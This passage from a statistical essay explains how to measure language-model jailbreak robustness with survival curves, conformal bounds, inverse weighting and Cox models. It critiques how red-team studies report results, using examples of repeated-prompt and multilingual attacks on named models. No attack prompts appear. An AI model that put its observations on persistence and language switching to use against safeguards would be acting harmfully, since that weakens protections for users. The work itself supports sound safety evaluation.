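(The shares broken for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are averages of the rates for prompts with and without tool hints.)

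GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are much closer on the AgentHarm score than on the share broken. One possible reason is that the score for each prompt is the highest reached on any plan the researchers ran. A prompt that breaks on the first plan gets one chance at a high score, while a prompt that never breaks gets ten. This raises the score of the model that resists longer, making it look more harmful. The two measures also differ in what they count. Tool hints raised GPT-5.1's AgentHarm score from 31.4 to 36.7 but lowered its share broken from 49.8% to 38.6%. The researchers suggest that agents sometimes complete a plan from what they already know, without using the tools that the benchmark checks for.

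The team also attacked three of the models in six other languages and compared the languages by their hazard ratios. For GPT-5.1, between 44% and 53% of prompts broke in each of the seven languages, but 77% broke in at least one. The 77% figure describes an attacker who can switch languages and so has up to seventy tries at each prompt instead of ten.

### How precise the curve is

Talokar and colleagues put 95% intervals around their curves with a formula that Major Greenwood published in 1926. It estimates the variance of S(k) as

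S(k)² × [d(1)/(n(1)(n(1) − d(1))) + … + d(k)/(n(k)(n(k) − d(k)))].

A break adds more to this sum when fewer targets remain under test. In the table with mixed budgets, the sum at attempt eight is 0.6, and G's break accounts for 0.5 of it because only two targets were still under test. The standard error is 0.25 × √0.6, or about 0.19. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from −13% to 63%, but the share of unbroken targets can't be negative. Calculating the interval for log(−log S(k)) and converting the ends back avoids this problem. Here that gives 2% to 63%, which is still wide because ten targets are clearly too few to estimate S(8) precisely.

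When all targets have the same budget, Greenwood's formula reduces to the usual variance of a proportion, S(1 − S)/n. For GPT-5.1, with 176 prompts, the estimate is 44.3%, with a 95% margin of error of 7.3 points.

This calculation treats the 176 prompts as independent, but they are four variants each of only 44 behaviours. If a model will help with one variant of a task, it will probably help with the other three. If all four variants always broke together, the researchers would effectively have 44 observations, and the interval would be twice as wide, at about 15 points either way. With a correlation of 0.5 between variants, it would be about 12 points either way. The variants can't always break together, since GPT-5.1 broke on different shares of the prompts with and without tool hints, so the right margin is between 7 and 15 points.

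Whether the prompts are independent can affect a conclusion. The share of prompts that broke GPT-5.1 was about 15 percentage points higher than the share that broke Claude Sonnet 4.5. If all the prompts were independent, the 95% interval for that gap would extend about 10 points either way and exclude zero. If the variants always succeeded or failed together, it would extend about 20 points either way and include zero. But both models faced the same behaviours, so comparing them behaviour by behaviour would probably give a narrower interval.

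A simple way to allow for clustering is to resample whole behaviours. The researcher draws 44 behaviours at random with replacement, keeps all four variants of each, recalculates the curve and M(K), and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. This assumes the researcher wants to generalise to other behaviours of the same kind. If they care only about these 44, the relevant uncertainty is how much the results would change if the same test were run again.

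When no target breaks, every d(j) in Greenwood's formula is zero, so the estimated variance is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100% unbroken. A direct calculation of the upper bound is better. If the true share of breakable targets is p, the chance that 20 independent targets all survive is (1 − p)^20. That chance falls to 5% when p is 13.9%, so after 0 breaks in 20 the one-sided 95% upper bound on p is 13.9%. To get the bound below 1%, a tester needs 299 targets with no breaks.

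Clustering weakens this evidence as well. If the 20 targets are five behaviours in four variants each, and all four variants of a behaviour always have the same outcome, the bound is 45%. The bound also applies only to the budget the tester used.

### Predicting how long a new prompt will last

A survival curve describes a whole set of targets, but a developer may also want to know how many times a model can answer a particular prompt before it produces something unsafe. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, call this number the time to unsafe sampling. It is T measured in generated responses. Censoring is severe because a prompt that draws an unsafe answer once in a million responses will almost certainly draw none in ten.

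One method computes a lower bound L for each prompt instead of estimating T, the number of responses up to and including the first unsafe one. It sets the bounds so that, for at least 90% of new prompts, the first unsafe response comes no earlier than response L. A prompt with a low bound may need stricter checks.

The researchers first draw many responses to a set of training prompts and fit a model that predicts quantiles of T from the text of a prompt. If the predicted 10% quantile is 40, the predicted chance of an unsafe response before the fortieth is 10%. Because these predictions may be badly wrong, the researchers then check them on a separate set of calibration prompts and choose the highest quantile level at which the estimated share of prompts failing before their predicted quantile is at most 10%. Using held-out cases in this way to correct a model's predictions is called conformal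 prediction.

Checking a predicted bound of 2,000 responses takes up to 2,000 responses, and the sampling budget is too small to do that for every prompt. The researchers therefore select each calibration prompt with some probability π, sample the selected prompts up to a preset predicted quantile, and don't sample the rest. If a sampled prompt fails too early, it counts 1/π times. For example, an early failure on a prompt with a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times, because on average three similar prompts were not selected for each one that was.

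Large weights make the estimate noisy, so Davidov and colleagues choose the selection probabilities that minimise the average weight within the budget. Suppose one prompt needs 100 responses, another needs 400, and the budget allows an expected total of 200. Selecting the prompts with probabilities 1 and 1/4 gives each the same expected number of responses and an average weight of 2.5. Probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 give the lowest average weight, 2.25. In general, as long as no probability reaches 1, a prompt that needs four times as many responses should have half the chance of selection.

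The guarantee allows for bad luck in the calibration data. With n calibration prompts, a largest possible weight of γ and a tolerance of δ, the method ensures with probability at least 1 − δ that the coverage, the share of new prompts whose bound holds, is at least

0.90 − √((2γ² + 5)/n × ln(1/δ)).

With 20,000 prompts and δ = 5%, the subtracted term is about 3 percentage points if the largest weight is 1 and about 18 points if it is 10. The formal guarantee can therefore be well below 90%. The researchers limit the weights by capping the number of responses for any one prompt, which also limits how high the bounds can go.

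In practice, coverage was much closer to 90%. One experiment used 100,000 simulated prompts with known risks. Without calibration, the predictions missed the 90% target. The optimised lottery stayed close to it and varied less than the alternatives. Another experiment used 99,442 sentences from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset and about 30 million completions from Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight model. The uncalibrated bounds were too cautious in this experiment, and a simpler lottery that ignored the prompts gave invalid and unstable bounds at small budgets. The optimised lottery kept coverage near 90% at every budget, and its bounds rose as the budget grew.

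These were ordinary sentence openings, not attacks, and an automated toxicity classifier labeled the completions as safe or unsafe. The theory allows the responses to one prompt to depend on each other, as they do when an attacker keeps revising a message, but it requires new prompts to come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. A red-teamer who searches for the worst prompts breaks that requirement. The 90% is an average over prompts, so if a developer picks out the prompts with the highest bounds, well under 90% of those bounds may hold.

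### Budgets that change during the test

Davidov and colleagues let the budget depend on the prompt but not on the model's answers. Human red-teamers usually break this rule because they spend longer on a conversation that seems promising. Two of the co-authors, Shai Feldman and Yaniv Romano, presented DAPRO, a method for dynamic budgets in multi-turn tests, in *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (2026).

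A changing budget can still give valid estimates if the tester decides at random whether to stop testing each target and records the probability used. Suppose 200 targets are unbroken after four attempts, and a program sorts the conversations into 80 that look promising for the attacker and 120 that don't. If the tester continued with all 200 to attempt eight, 40 of the promising targets and 12 of the others would break, or 26% in total. To save money, the tester continues with every promising target but only a quarter of the others, chosen at random. On average, this selects 30 of the others, and 3 of them break.

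| Treatment of the 90 stopped targets | Calculation | Estimated share broken |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 43/110 | 39% |
| Count them as unbroken | 43/200 | 21.5% |
| Weight by 1/probability | (40 + 3 × 4)/200 | 26% |

The Kaplan–Meier estimator would also give 39%, because it assumes that the targets still under test are like those that have left. The weighted estimate doesn't rely on that assumption. If the program is bad at telling which conversations are promising, it wastes budget, but the average of the estimate stays the same.

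If the tester makes several such decisions, the chance of still testing a target at attempt k is the product of the probabilities of continuing up to that point. A break at attempt k gets a weight of one divided by that product. The draws may depend on anything in the conversation so far, but not on further information about how the target will behave later, such as a tester's unrecorded hunch.

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) sets out the same weighting for a stream of tasks in which earlier results determine how much testing the next task gets. It requires the probability of observing each outcome to stay above a fixed minimum. If the tester in the example never continued with an unpromising target, there would be no breaks to weight, and nobody could recover the missing 12.

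The probability of continuing can be very small, but the estimate then varies widely from one test to the next. If the tester continued with only 1% of the unpromising targets, none of them would break in about eight tests out of nine, and the estimate would be 20%. In most of the remaining tests, one would break and be counted a hundred times, giving an estimate of 70%. The estimates still average 26% over many tests, but a single test would be either 6 points too low or at least 44 points too high.

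Maor Lotan and colleagues reduce this noise with predictions. They fill in a predicted chance of failure for each task they don't run, and use the tasks they do run to correct the estimate. The estimate is still right on average if the predictions are poor, and better predictions make it steadier. They tested the method by predicting how many steps an AI agent needs to finish ordinary tasks in software engineering, document retrieval and instruction following. Coverage came close to the 90% target, with tighter bounds than a simpler method that also used inverse weights. These tasks don't involve an opponent, so the results show that the weighting works with limited budgets, but not how noisy it would be in a jailbreak test.

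The tester knows the probabilities because the tester sets them. *Conformal prediction for censored life history data* (2026) uses the same inverse weights for histories that end early for outside reasons, but there the analyst must estimate the probability that observation continues, which adds error. A red-teamer can avoid this error by logging each probability when making the draw. A comparison of safeguards needs such a log for both arms, because a safeguard changes the conversations and therefore how often the tester stops.

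## Why averages over successful attacks mislead

A red-teamer can avoid survival curves and weights by averaging the number of attempts over only the attacks that succeeded. For the ten targets in the earlier table, this average was 3.6 attempts, but it described only the eight weakest. Comparing two such averages is even riskier, because a safeguard that protects many targets and weakens none can appear to shorten the time to first failure.

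### A safeguard that seems to backfire

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 2,000 targets, 1,000 to each arm, with a budget of ten attempts per target. Half the targets are soft and half are hard. Without the safeguard, a soft target has a 50% chance of breaking at each attempt and a hard one has a 10% chance. The safeguard does nothing for the soft targets but makes the hard ones unbreakable. On average, the results are:

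| | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Soft targets broken, out of 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Hard targets broken, out of 500 | 326 | 0 |
| Average attempts, broken soft targets | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Average attempts, broken hard targets | 4.65 | none broke |
| Average attempts, all broken targets | 3.04 | 1.99 |
| Share of all targets unbroken | 17% | 50% |
| M(10), all targets | 4.26 | 6.00 |

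With the safeguard, the average number of attempts among broken targets falls from 3.04 to 1.99, although no target became easier to break. The safeguard kept 326 hard targets from being broken. These would have taken 4.65 attempts on average without it, so the average now includes only targets that break quickly. The restricted mean M(10), which counts each unbroken target as ten attempts, rises from 4.26 to 6.00.

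Anyone who has S(K) and M(K) can calculate the average over broken targets. M(K) includes K attempts for each unbroken target, so subtracting those and dividing by the share broken gives

average over broken targets = (M(K) − K × S(K)) / (1 − S(K)).

Without the safeguard, the average over broken targets is (4.26 − 1.75)/0.825, or 3.04. The calculation can't be reversed, because this average contains no information about how many targets survived.

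Suppose a developer removes this safeguard. The average over broken targets rises from 1.99 to 3.04 attempts, so the developer could report that the model now lasts 50% longer, even though 326 more targets break.

A larger budget makes the comparison in this example more misleading. With 50 attempts, almost all the hard targets break without the safeguard, and they take longer to break. The averages over successful attacks become 5.86 attempts without the safeguard and 2.00 with it.

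### The argument, one premise at a time

The example follows a general argument:

1. Random assignment gives both arms the same mix of targets, on average.
2. The safeguard changes which targets break within the budget.
3. The broken targets in one arm therefore differ in difficulty from the broken targets in the other.
4. Harder targets take longer to break.
5. So the average times of the broken targets can differ even if the safeguard doesn't change how long any of them lasts.

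Random assignment balances the starting mix of prompts between two versions of a model, apart from chance differences. Testing both versions on the same prompts matches the mix exactly, without randomising.

If the success rates with and without the safeguard differ by more than chance can explain, the safeguard changes which targets break. But equal success rates don't prove that the same targets broke. For example, fine-tuning might teach a model to refuse a hundred requests it used to answer and to answer a hundred it used to refuse.

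If every target breaks within the budget in both arms, the average over broken targets is the average over all targets, and the comparison is sound. It is also sound if the same targets survive in both arms, but then it applies only to the targets that broke.

A safeguard can also change which targets break without changing the mix of difficulty among them. This would happen if it protected soft and hard targets in equal proportion. That seems unlikely for most safeguards, because a filter or a round of fine-tuning usually works better on some requests than on others, and it would be a coincidence if those differences were unrelated to difficulty.

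Harder targets take longer to break almost by definition, since a hard target is one with a low chance of breaking at each attempt. This link disappears only if all the targets are equally hard.

### Identical targets don't solve the problem

Suppose every target has a 10% chance of breaking at each attempt, and the safeguard halves it to 5%. All targets are equally difficult without the safeguard, so the mix of targets that break can't distort the comparison between the two arms. With no limit on attempts, the true average time to first failure doubles from 10 attempts to 20.

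With a budget of ten attempts, the average number of attempts over broken targets rises only from 4.65 to 5.08, while M(10) rises from 6.51 to 8.03 and the share of unbroken targets rises from 35% to 60%.

The average barely changes because it includes only targets that break within ten attempts. If the chance of breaking is tiny and the same on every attempt, a target that does break is about equally likely to do so on any of the ten. The average is then close to 5.5, which is the upper limit whenever the chance is the same on every attempt. Cutting that chance from 10% to 0.1% therefore raises the average only from 4.65 to 5.49, even though 99% of targets now survive all ten attempts.

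In this example, a larger budget brings the averages much closer to the true values of 10 and 20. With 50 attempts, they are 9.74 and 15.83, because most targets break in both arms. The average over broken targets depends heavily on the budget unless almost all targets break.

### What the difference in averages estimates

Fujita and Hattori (2026), in *When AI Generates Covariates*, prove a result that identifies exactly what such a comparison measures. It covers any variable that arises after treatment and that the analyst uses to select cases. If the variable is whether the target broke within the budget, the difference between the two averages estimates

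E[T(1) | T(1) ≤ K] − E[T(0) | T(0) ≤ K],

where E stands for an average and the vertical bar means "among targets for which".

The proof has two steps. First, the observed time in the safeguard arm is T(1), so the observed average is the average of T(1) among targets in that arm with T(1) ≤ K. Second, the researcher assigned the arms at random, so the targets in that arm are typical of all the targets, and the observed average is therefore the average of T(1) among all targets with T(1) ≤ K. The same steps give the average without the safeguard.

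The first average covers the targets that would break with the safeguard, and the second covers those that would break without it. A bigger test estimates each average more precisely, but their difference still isn't the effect of the safeguard on any one set of targets, unless the same targets would break in both arms or some other special condition holds.

*Interpretations of Studies on SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination and Post-acute COVID-19 Sequelae* makes the same point about long COVID. The people who would catch the virus if vaccinated differ from those who would catch it if unvaccinated, so comparing long-term illness among infected people in the two groups mixes the vaccine's effect on illness with its effect on who gets infected.

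Fujita and Hattori wrote mainly about variables that AI systems extract from notes and conversations, and red-teamers could easily create such a variable. For example, a researcher might ask a language model to rate the attacker's persistence from each transcript, then compare the arms among persistent attackers only. A safeguard that refuses more often gives attackers more occasions to persist, so attackers with the same rating in the two arms may be quite different people. Rating persistence in a warm-up exercise before assignment would avoid this problem, but the exercise might change how people attack. Blackwell (2025) analyses this trade-off for experiments in general.

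If the researcher assigned the safeguard with different probabilities for different topics, the formula above applies only within a topic. Pooling the topics then adds a second error, because the arms started with different mixes of topics.

### Four groups of targets

In 2002, the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed grouping cases by what would happen to them under both treatments. They called this principal stratification. For a safeguard and a fixed budget, it gives four groups:

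| Group | Breaks without safeguard | Breaks with safeguard | Share in the first example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-broken | yes | yes | 50% |
| Protected | yes | no | 33% |
| Exposed | no | yes | 0% |
| Never-broken | no | no | 17% |

(The shares assume that a soft target breaks at the same attempt in both arms, since the safeguard doesn't affect it.)

Without the safeguard, the broken targets are the always-broken and protected groups, and with it they are the always-broken and exposed groups. In the first example, the 3.04 is therefore an average over two groups, while the 1.99 is an average over only one of them.

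A target's group doesn't depend on the arm it lands in. *Hard, harder, hardest* explains that the groups therefore work like a trait recorded before the trial, so a comparison within one group is still randomised. In the always-broken group, the safeguard's effect on time is well defined. In the first example it is zero, because this group consists of soft targets that last 1.99 attempts in both arms.

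A single test shows a target's outcome with or without the safeguard, but not both, so a target that breaks without the safeguard may be always-broken or protected. From the two success rates in the example, a researcher could conclude only that always-broken targets make up between about a third and a half of all targets.

Statisticians disagree about whether an effect on such a group is worth estimating. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects that the group is an unknown part of the population and may be small or empty, and that estimating the effect requires assumptions no real experiment could refute. At a panel published in *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen similarly objected to studying the amount of virus in people who would catch HIV with or without a vaccine, because nobody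 can say who those people are. Devan Mehrotra defended the approach, which his team had chosen in advance as the main analysis of a landmark trial.

The defenders' case is stronger in medicine than for time to first failure. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* considers a trial that measures quality of life after a year. Patients who have died have no quality of life to record, so a comparison of quality of life alone has to account for how survivors differ between arms. An unbroken target, however, does have a time to first failure, and M(K) and the survival curve both allow for it, so there is no need to drop the target.

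The medical problem does arise if the researcher wants to know how harmful the successful answers are, since an attack that fails produces no harmful answer to grade. The always-broken group may then be the natural one to study. (Researchers can put bounds on the effect in this group.)

### When the selection does no harm

In *Effects Conditional on Post-Treatment Events Generated by Independent Mechanisms*, Piccininni and Stensrud (2026) describe a case in which comparing only survivors is valid. They imagine a trial of cosmetic surgery in which the anaesthetic kills a few patients through a rare genetic reaction. If the genes involved are unrelated to general health, the surgery arm loses healthy and frail patients in equal proportion. The survivors in the two arms are then equally healthy on average, so comparing their quality of life is fair.

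Comparing only the patients who survive avoids selection bias only if the chance of surviving equals a factor that depends only on the treatment multiplied by a factor that depends only on the patient. In a comparison of broken targets, the equivalent of surviving is breaking within the budget, because only those targets stay in the analysis. The safeguard must therefore reduce the chance of breaking within the budget by the same proportion for soft and hard targets.

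An identity check could turn away half of all users at random before their first message. In the first example, the share of soft targets that break would then fall from 99.9% to 50%, and the share of hard targets from 65% to 33%. The mix of broken targets and their average of 3.04 attempts would stay the same. A researcher comparing these averages would correctly conclude that the check doesn't slow down the attackers it lets through. The comparison would be unbiased, but it would miss the check's whole benefit, which is to raise M(10) from 4.26 to 7.13.

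The same condition doesn't make it safe to compare the targets that stayed unbroken. Piccininni and Stensrud discuss a similar puzzle from medicine. Babies of mothers who smoke are more likely to have a low birth weight and more likely to die, yet among babies with a low birth weight, those of smokers are less likely to die. One explanation is that when the mother doesn't smoke, a low birth weight is more likely to have a more dangerous cause, such as a birth defect. If smoking and these other causes lead to low birth weight independently, the comparison is distorted among babies with a low birth weight but not among the others.

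For safeguards, the exception is narrow because a safeguard that slows attacks usually also pushes some of them past the budget. If a safeguard halves every target's chance of breaking at each attempt in the earlier example, the share of soft targets that break falls slightly, from 99.9% to 94%, while the share of hard ones falls much further, from 65% to 40%. The average over broken targets rises from 3.04 to 3.90, and M(10) rises from 4.26 to 5.90.

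The comparison stays valid under a delay only if the delayed attacks still succeed before the budget runs out. For example, if the budget is 100 attempts and a safeguard moves every break from attempts 1–3 to attempts 4–6, the times change but the same targets break.

### How common and how serious the mistake is

Experimenters in other fields often select cases based on what happened after treatment. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) reviewed 75 experimental articles published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014 in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*. In 35 (46.7%), the researchers had dropped cases or adjusted their results using variables that the treatment could have affected. In nine, the article's own analysis showed that the treatment had affected the variable.

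This is a count of how often the practice occurs, not of how many conclusions were wrong. Some of the variables may have barely responded to the treatment. To explain the possible damage, Montgomery and colleagues give a formula for the simple case in which each trait adds a fixed amount to the outcome. The error caused by an unmeasured trait is

effect of the trait on the outcome × difference in the average trait between the selected groups.

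In the first example, the trait is being a hard target. Among broken targets, hard ones take 2.66 more attempts on average (4.65 − 1.99). They make up 39% of the broken targets without the safeguard and none with it. Multiplying 2.66 by −0.39 gives about −1.05, which is the entire difference between the average with the safeguard (1.99) and the average without it (3.04).

Both factors can be positive or negative, so the error can go in either direction, and it has no maximum size. If the selected groups also differ in unrecorded traits, researchers can't correct the error using the recorded traits alone.

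In *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, Coppock (2018) reanalysed a study closer to the red-teaming case. The original researchers had emailed American election officials with a question about voting, signing some emails with Latino names and others with non-Latino white names. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of those with non-Latino white names. The researchers then compared how friendly the replies were, which they could do only for emails that got a reply.

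Among those emails, the share with friendly replies was 3.5 percentage points lower for Latino names, and the 95% interval included zero. When Coppock kept every email and counted an unanswered one as not friendly, the gap was 6.1 points and the interval excluded zero. The two figures measure different things, and most of the extra gap may reflect the lower reply rate for Latino names. But a reader who saw only the first figure could conclude that there was no clear evidence of worse treatment.

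Coppock also used the original study's matched pairs, in which similar officials had received different names. Among the 719 pairs in which both officials replied, the gap was 5.6 points. This estimate assumes that both would also have replied if the names had been swapped, which nobody can verify. Without that assumption, the gap among officials who would reply to either name could be anywhere from 66 points less friendly to 65 points more friendly.

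Red-teamers can match pairs more closely by giving both versions of a model the same prompt, although a prompt that broke both versions once might not do so again.

### Medians in a study of repeated prompts

In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) tested three small open-weight models on 60 harmful prompts from a public benchmark, 20 from each of three categories. He sent each prompt to each model word for word, in a new conversation each time, until the model complied or ten attempts had failed. All three models therefore started with the same mix of prompts.

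The reported medians for two of the models are both two attempts, even though one broke on 10% of the prompts and the other on 52%. The last column below applies the usual definition of a median to the published survival curves. (The counts come from rounded percentages.)

| Model | Prompts broken, out of 60 | Reported median | Median over all 60 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6 | 2 | more than 10 |
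| Phi-3 Mini | 31 | 2 | between 6 and 10 |
| Qwen 3 | 4 | 6 | more than 10 |

The survival curve for Phi-3 Mini is 0.57 after five attempts and 0.48 after ten, so it can't have crossed one half at attempt two. The curve for Llama 3.2 never falls below 0.90.

The likely explanation is that the medians cover only the broken prompts. This is an inference from the published numbers, not an established criticism of the study. Topol doesn't describe the medians this way, and according to a note to the table, a dash replaces the median when more than half the prompts are unbroken. But the results by category fit the explanation well. Llama 3.2 has a reported median of seven attempts for misinformation prompts, although it broke on only one of the 20. That prompt presumably succeeded on the seventh attempt.

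Topol cites this seven, along with an eight for Qwen 3 that is based on three broken prompts, as evidence that the two models last much longer than Phi-3 Mini on misinformation. They probably do, but the survival curves are much better evidence. After ten attempts, 95% and 85% of these prompts, respectively, were still unbroken, compared with 20% for Phi-3 Mini.

The study's main conclusions don't depend on the medians. Topol used all 60 prompts, including the unbroken ones, both to estimate the survival curves and to compare them with log-rank tests. There was a clear difference between Phi-3 Mini and each of the other two models (p < 0.0001), but no clear difference between Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 (p = 0.48). He also calls the work preliminary. But a reader who looked only at the medians would rank Llama 3.2 level with Phi-3 Mini, which broke on five times as many prompts.

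The judge adds some uncertainty. When Topol checked it against human labels on 749 examples from another dataset, it agreed with 76.5% of them.

### Does drifting make a conversation safer?

A related mistake can arise when a variable depends on how long the target lasted. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) studied how long nine language models stuck to a correct answer under pressure. Each conversation started with one of 700 exam-style questions. The user then sent up to eight stock challenges, such as asking whether the model was sure or claiming that most people disagreed. A model failed when it first gave a wrong answer. The data cover 36,951 turns.

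Li and colleagues kept only the conversations in which the model's first answer was correct, which makes sense because a model can't abandon a correct answer it never gave. But each model answers a different set of questions correctly, so differences between models partly reflect differences between questions. A weak model may answer mostly easy questions correctly, and look steadier than it is because it is harder to mislead on those. All nine models faced the same questions, so the researchers could check for this by repeating the comparison on the questions that every model first answered correctly.

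The researchers measured drift as the distance in meaning between each user message and the previous one, and added these distances up over the conversation. A sudden jump between messages raised the risk of failure but, surprisingly, a large cumulative total was "protective". The researchers suggest that models adapt to a conversation that keeps shifting.

A running total of drift also grows with the number of turns. Suppose every message is 0.5 away from the last, and drift has no effect on failure. A conversation that fails at turn two has a total of 0.5, one that fails at turn five has 2.0, and one that survives all eight turns has 3.5. If the analyst uses totals that stop at the failure, high drift will seem to protect conversations, because those that survive longer accumulate more of it.

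Whether this happened depends on the statistical model. One analysis used a Cox model, which estimates how each variable multiplies the hazard. At each turn, the model compares the total drift so far in conversations that have lasted equally long. These totals cover the same number of messages, so conversation length can't explain the result.

The other analysis used accelerated failure time models, which estimate how much each variable stretches or shortens the time to failure. These models used a summary of drift for each whole conversation, and neither the main text nor the appendices specify whether the summary stops at the failure. If it does, the finding that cumulative drift stretches survival by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6 could be largely arithmetic. (This is again an inference from the study's definitions, not a published criticism.)

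Two other results bear on this, but they support different conclusions. One of the accelerated failure time models had a prediction error of 0.000 at the last turn. This could happen if the model's drift summary revealed how long each conversation had lasted, although an unusual treatment of the surviving conversations at the last turn could also produce it. But Li and colleagues report that the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift had a median survival of 4.2 turns, against nearly eight for low-risk conversations. If the totals stopped at the failure, the pattern should be the opposite. A real protective effect should also produce the opposite pattern, unless some other variable outweighed it.

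Li and colleagues respond to the general worry by noting that the two kinds of model agree, which they take as evidence that the effect is not a "statistical artifact". The Cox result is the stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on conversation length. But the agreement adds little if the failure time was built into the other models' data. The Cox model also has a problem, because conversations that have already survived several jumps may have been more resistant to failure from the start. Recalculating the second analysis with drift from only the first two turns, among conversations that lasted at least two turns, would remove the arithmetic problem.

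### What a success costs the attacker

People may want the average over successful attacks because it sounds like the price of a jailbreak. Usually it is too low, since it leaves out the attempts spent on targets that never broke. An attacker who tries each target up to K times and then moves on makes M(K) attempts per target on average and succeeds on a share 1 − S(K) of them. The cost per success is therefore

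M(K) / (1 − S(K)).

In the first example, the number of attempts per success is 5.2 without the safeguard and 12.0 with it. The averages over broken targets, 3.04 and 1.99, were too low in both arms and ranked the arms in the wrong order. For the identical targets, the number of attempts per success is exactly 10 without the safeguard and 20 with it, which matches the true doubling.

The average over successful attacks is a fair measure of an attacker's effort if nearly every target breaks, or if the attacker can recognise hopeless targets and skip them. In the first example, an attacker who could spot the hard targets would attack only the soft ones and need about two attempts per success in either arm. Real attackers may have some of this ability, so with the safeguard they probably need between 2 and 12 attempts per success.

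A defender may also have a good reason to look only at successful attacks. Suppose the developer adds a monitor that shuts down any session that hasn't succeeded after three attempts. The monitor can stop only the breaks that would have come at attempt four or later, which are 31% of breaks without the safeguard and 12% with it. The monitor therefore stops a smaller share of breaks when the safeguard is in place. Even so, the safeguard reduces the number of targets that break despite the monitor from 573 to 438 out of 1,000.

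## Comparing risk among targets that have not yet failed

The hazard at attempt six is calculated only from targets that withstood the first five. A red-teamer who compares two safeguards by their hazards, usually with a Cox model, is therefore comparing groups determined by what happened after treatment. Averages over successful attacks have the same problem because they leave out the targets that survived.

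### The Cox model

The statistician David Cox published the model in 1972. In its simplest form it is

h(k) = h₀(k) × exp(βx),

where x is 1 for a target with the safeguard and 0 for a target without it. The baseline hazard h₀(k) is the hazard without the safeguard, and it can rise or fall from one attempt to the next in any pattern. The safeguard multiplies it by exp(β), the hazard ratio. A ratio of 0.5 means that, among targets not yet broken, those with the safeguard break half as often. The model assumes that this ratio is the same at every attempt, which statisticians call proportional hazards.

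An analyst can estimate the hazard ratio without knowing the baseline hazard. Suppose 40 targets with the safeguard and 20 without it are unbroken when the next break comes. If the ratio is 0.5, the two groups have the same total risk, so the break is equally likely to come from either. If the ratio is 1, the chance that it comes from the safeguard group is two in three. The Cox estimate is the ratio that makes the observed sequence of breaks most likely. A censored target counts among the unbroken until its test stops, so the same analysis can include targets with different budgets.

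### A filter that halves every risk

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 1,000 targets to a model with a filter and 1,000 to the same model without it. Half the targets are soft and have a 40% chance of breaking at each attempt without the filter. The other half are hard and have a 4% chance. The filter halves both chances, to 20% and 2%, and it does so at every attempt for as long as the test lasts. On average, the results are:

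| Attempt | Soft share of unbroken targets, no filter | Soft share, filter | Hazard, no filter | Hazard, filter | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 22.0% | 11.0% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 28% | 40% | 14.1% | 9.2% | 0.65 |
| 6 | 9% | 27% | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.95 |
| 8 | 4% | 19% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 1.04 |
| 15 | 0.1% | 6% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0% | 0.3% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0.51 |

The filter's effect on each target never changes, but a reader who saw only the last column might conclude that the filter works at first, wears off by attempt six, slightly helps attackers at attempt eight and then starts working again.

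The pattern arises because soft targets break sooner than hard ones in both arms, and much sooner without the filter. By attempt eight, 14 soft and 376 hard targets are left without the filter, and 105 soft and 434 hard targets are left with it. The hazard is (105 × 0.20 + 434 × 0.02)/539, or 5.5%, with the filter and (14 × 0.40 + 376 × 0.04)/390, or 5.3%, without it. The filter halves the risk of every target, but it also keeps many soft targets in the test, and by attempt eight the two effects roughly cancel. Later the soft targets run out in the filter arm too, and the ratio returns to 0.50.

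Random assignment balanced the arms only at attempt one. The targets that reach attempt eight with the filter are those with T(1) ≥ 8, and the targets that reach it without the filter are those with T(0) ≥ 8. Testing more targets doesn't make these two groups more alike.

Each point on the survival curves is a fraction of all 1,000 targets, so the curves don't have this distortion. After 15 attempts, 39% of targets are unbroken with the filter and 27% without it. The restricted mean M(10) is 6.8 attempts with the filter and 5.4 without it.

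A single hazard ratio from a Cox model fitted to these data is a weighted average of the hazard ratios at each attempt, so it depends on the budget of attempts. In a very large test, it would be about 0.55 with a budget of three attempts and 0.69 with a budget of fifteen.

The distortion disappears if all the targets are equally hard, because those that survive are then no harder than those that failed. It also disappears if the safeguard does nothing, because the same kinds of target then survive in both arms. A test of whether the safeguard has any effect, such as the log-rank test, is therefore still valid. The distortion is a problem when the researcher interprets the size of the ratio, or its value at a later attempt.

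### A falling hazard in one model

The same process can produce a misleading pattern in a single arm. Without the filter, the hazard in the table falls from 22% to 4%, although no target becomes harder to break.

Topol plotted hazard curves for the three small models he attacked with repeated prompts. The hazard stayed roughly level for Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 but fell for Phi-3 Mini. He calls the first six attempts on Phi-3 Mini a "vulnerability window" in which its guardrails weaken, and suggests monitoring more closely or resetting the context during that window.

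The study's design makes this explanation doubtful. Every attempt used the same wording and, on the most natural reading of the protocol, started a new conversation. A model with no record of the earlier attempts should be as likely to comply on the tenth as on the first. A context reset wouldn't help, since each attempt already starts with one.

Phi-3 Mini was much weaker on some prompts than on others. These counts, which come from rounded percentages, show when each category of prompt broke:

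| Category | Prompts | Broken at attempts 1–5 | Broken at attempts 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 20 | 15 | 1 |
| General harm | 20 | 7 | 3 |
| Illegal activities | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 60 | 26 | 5 |

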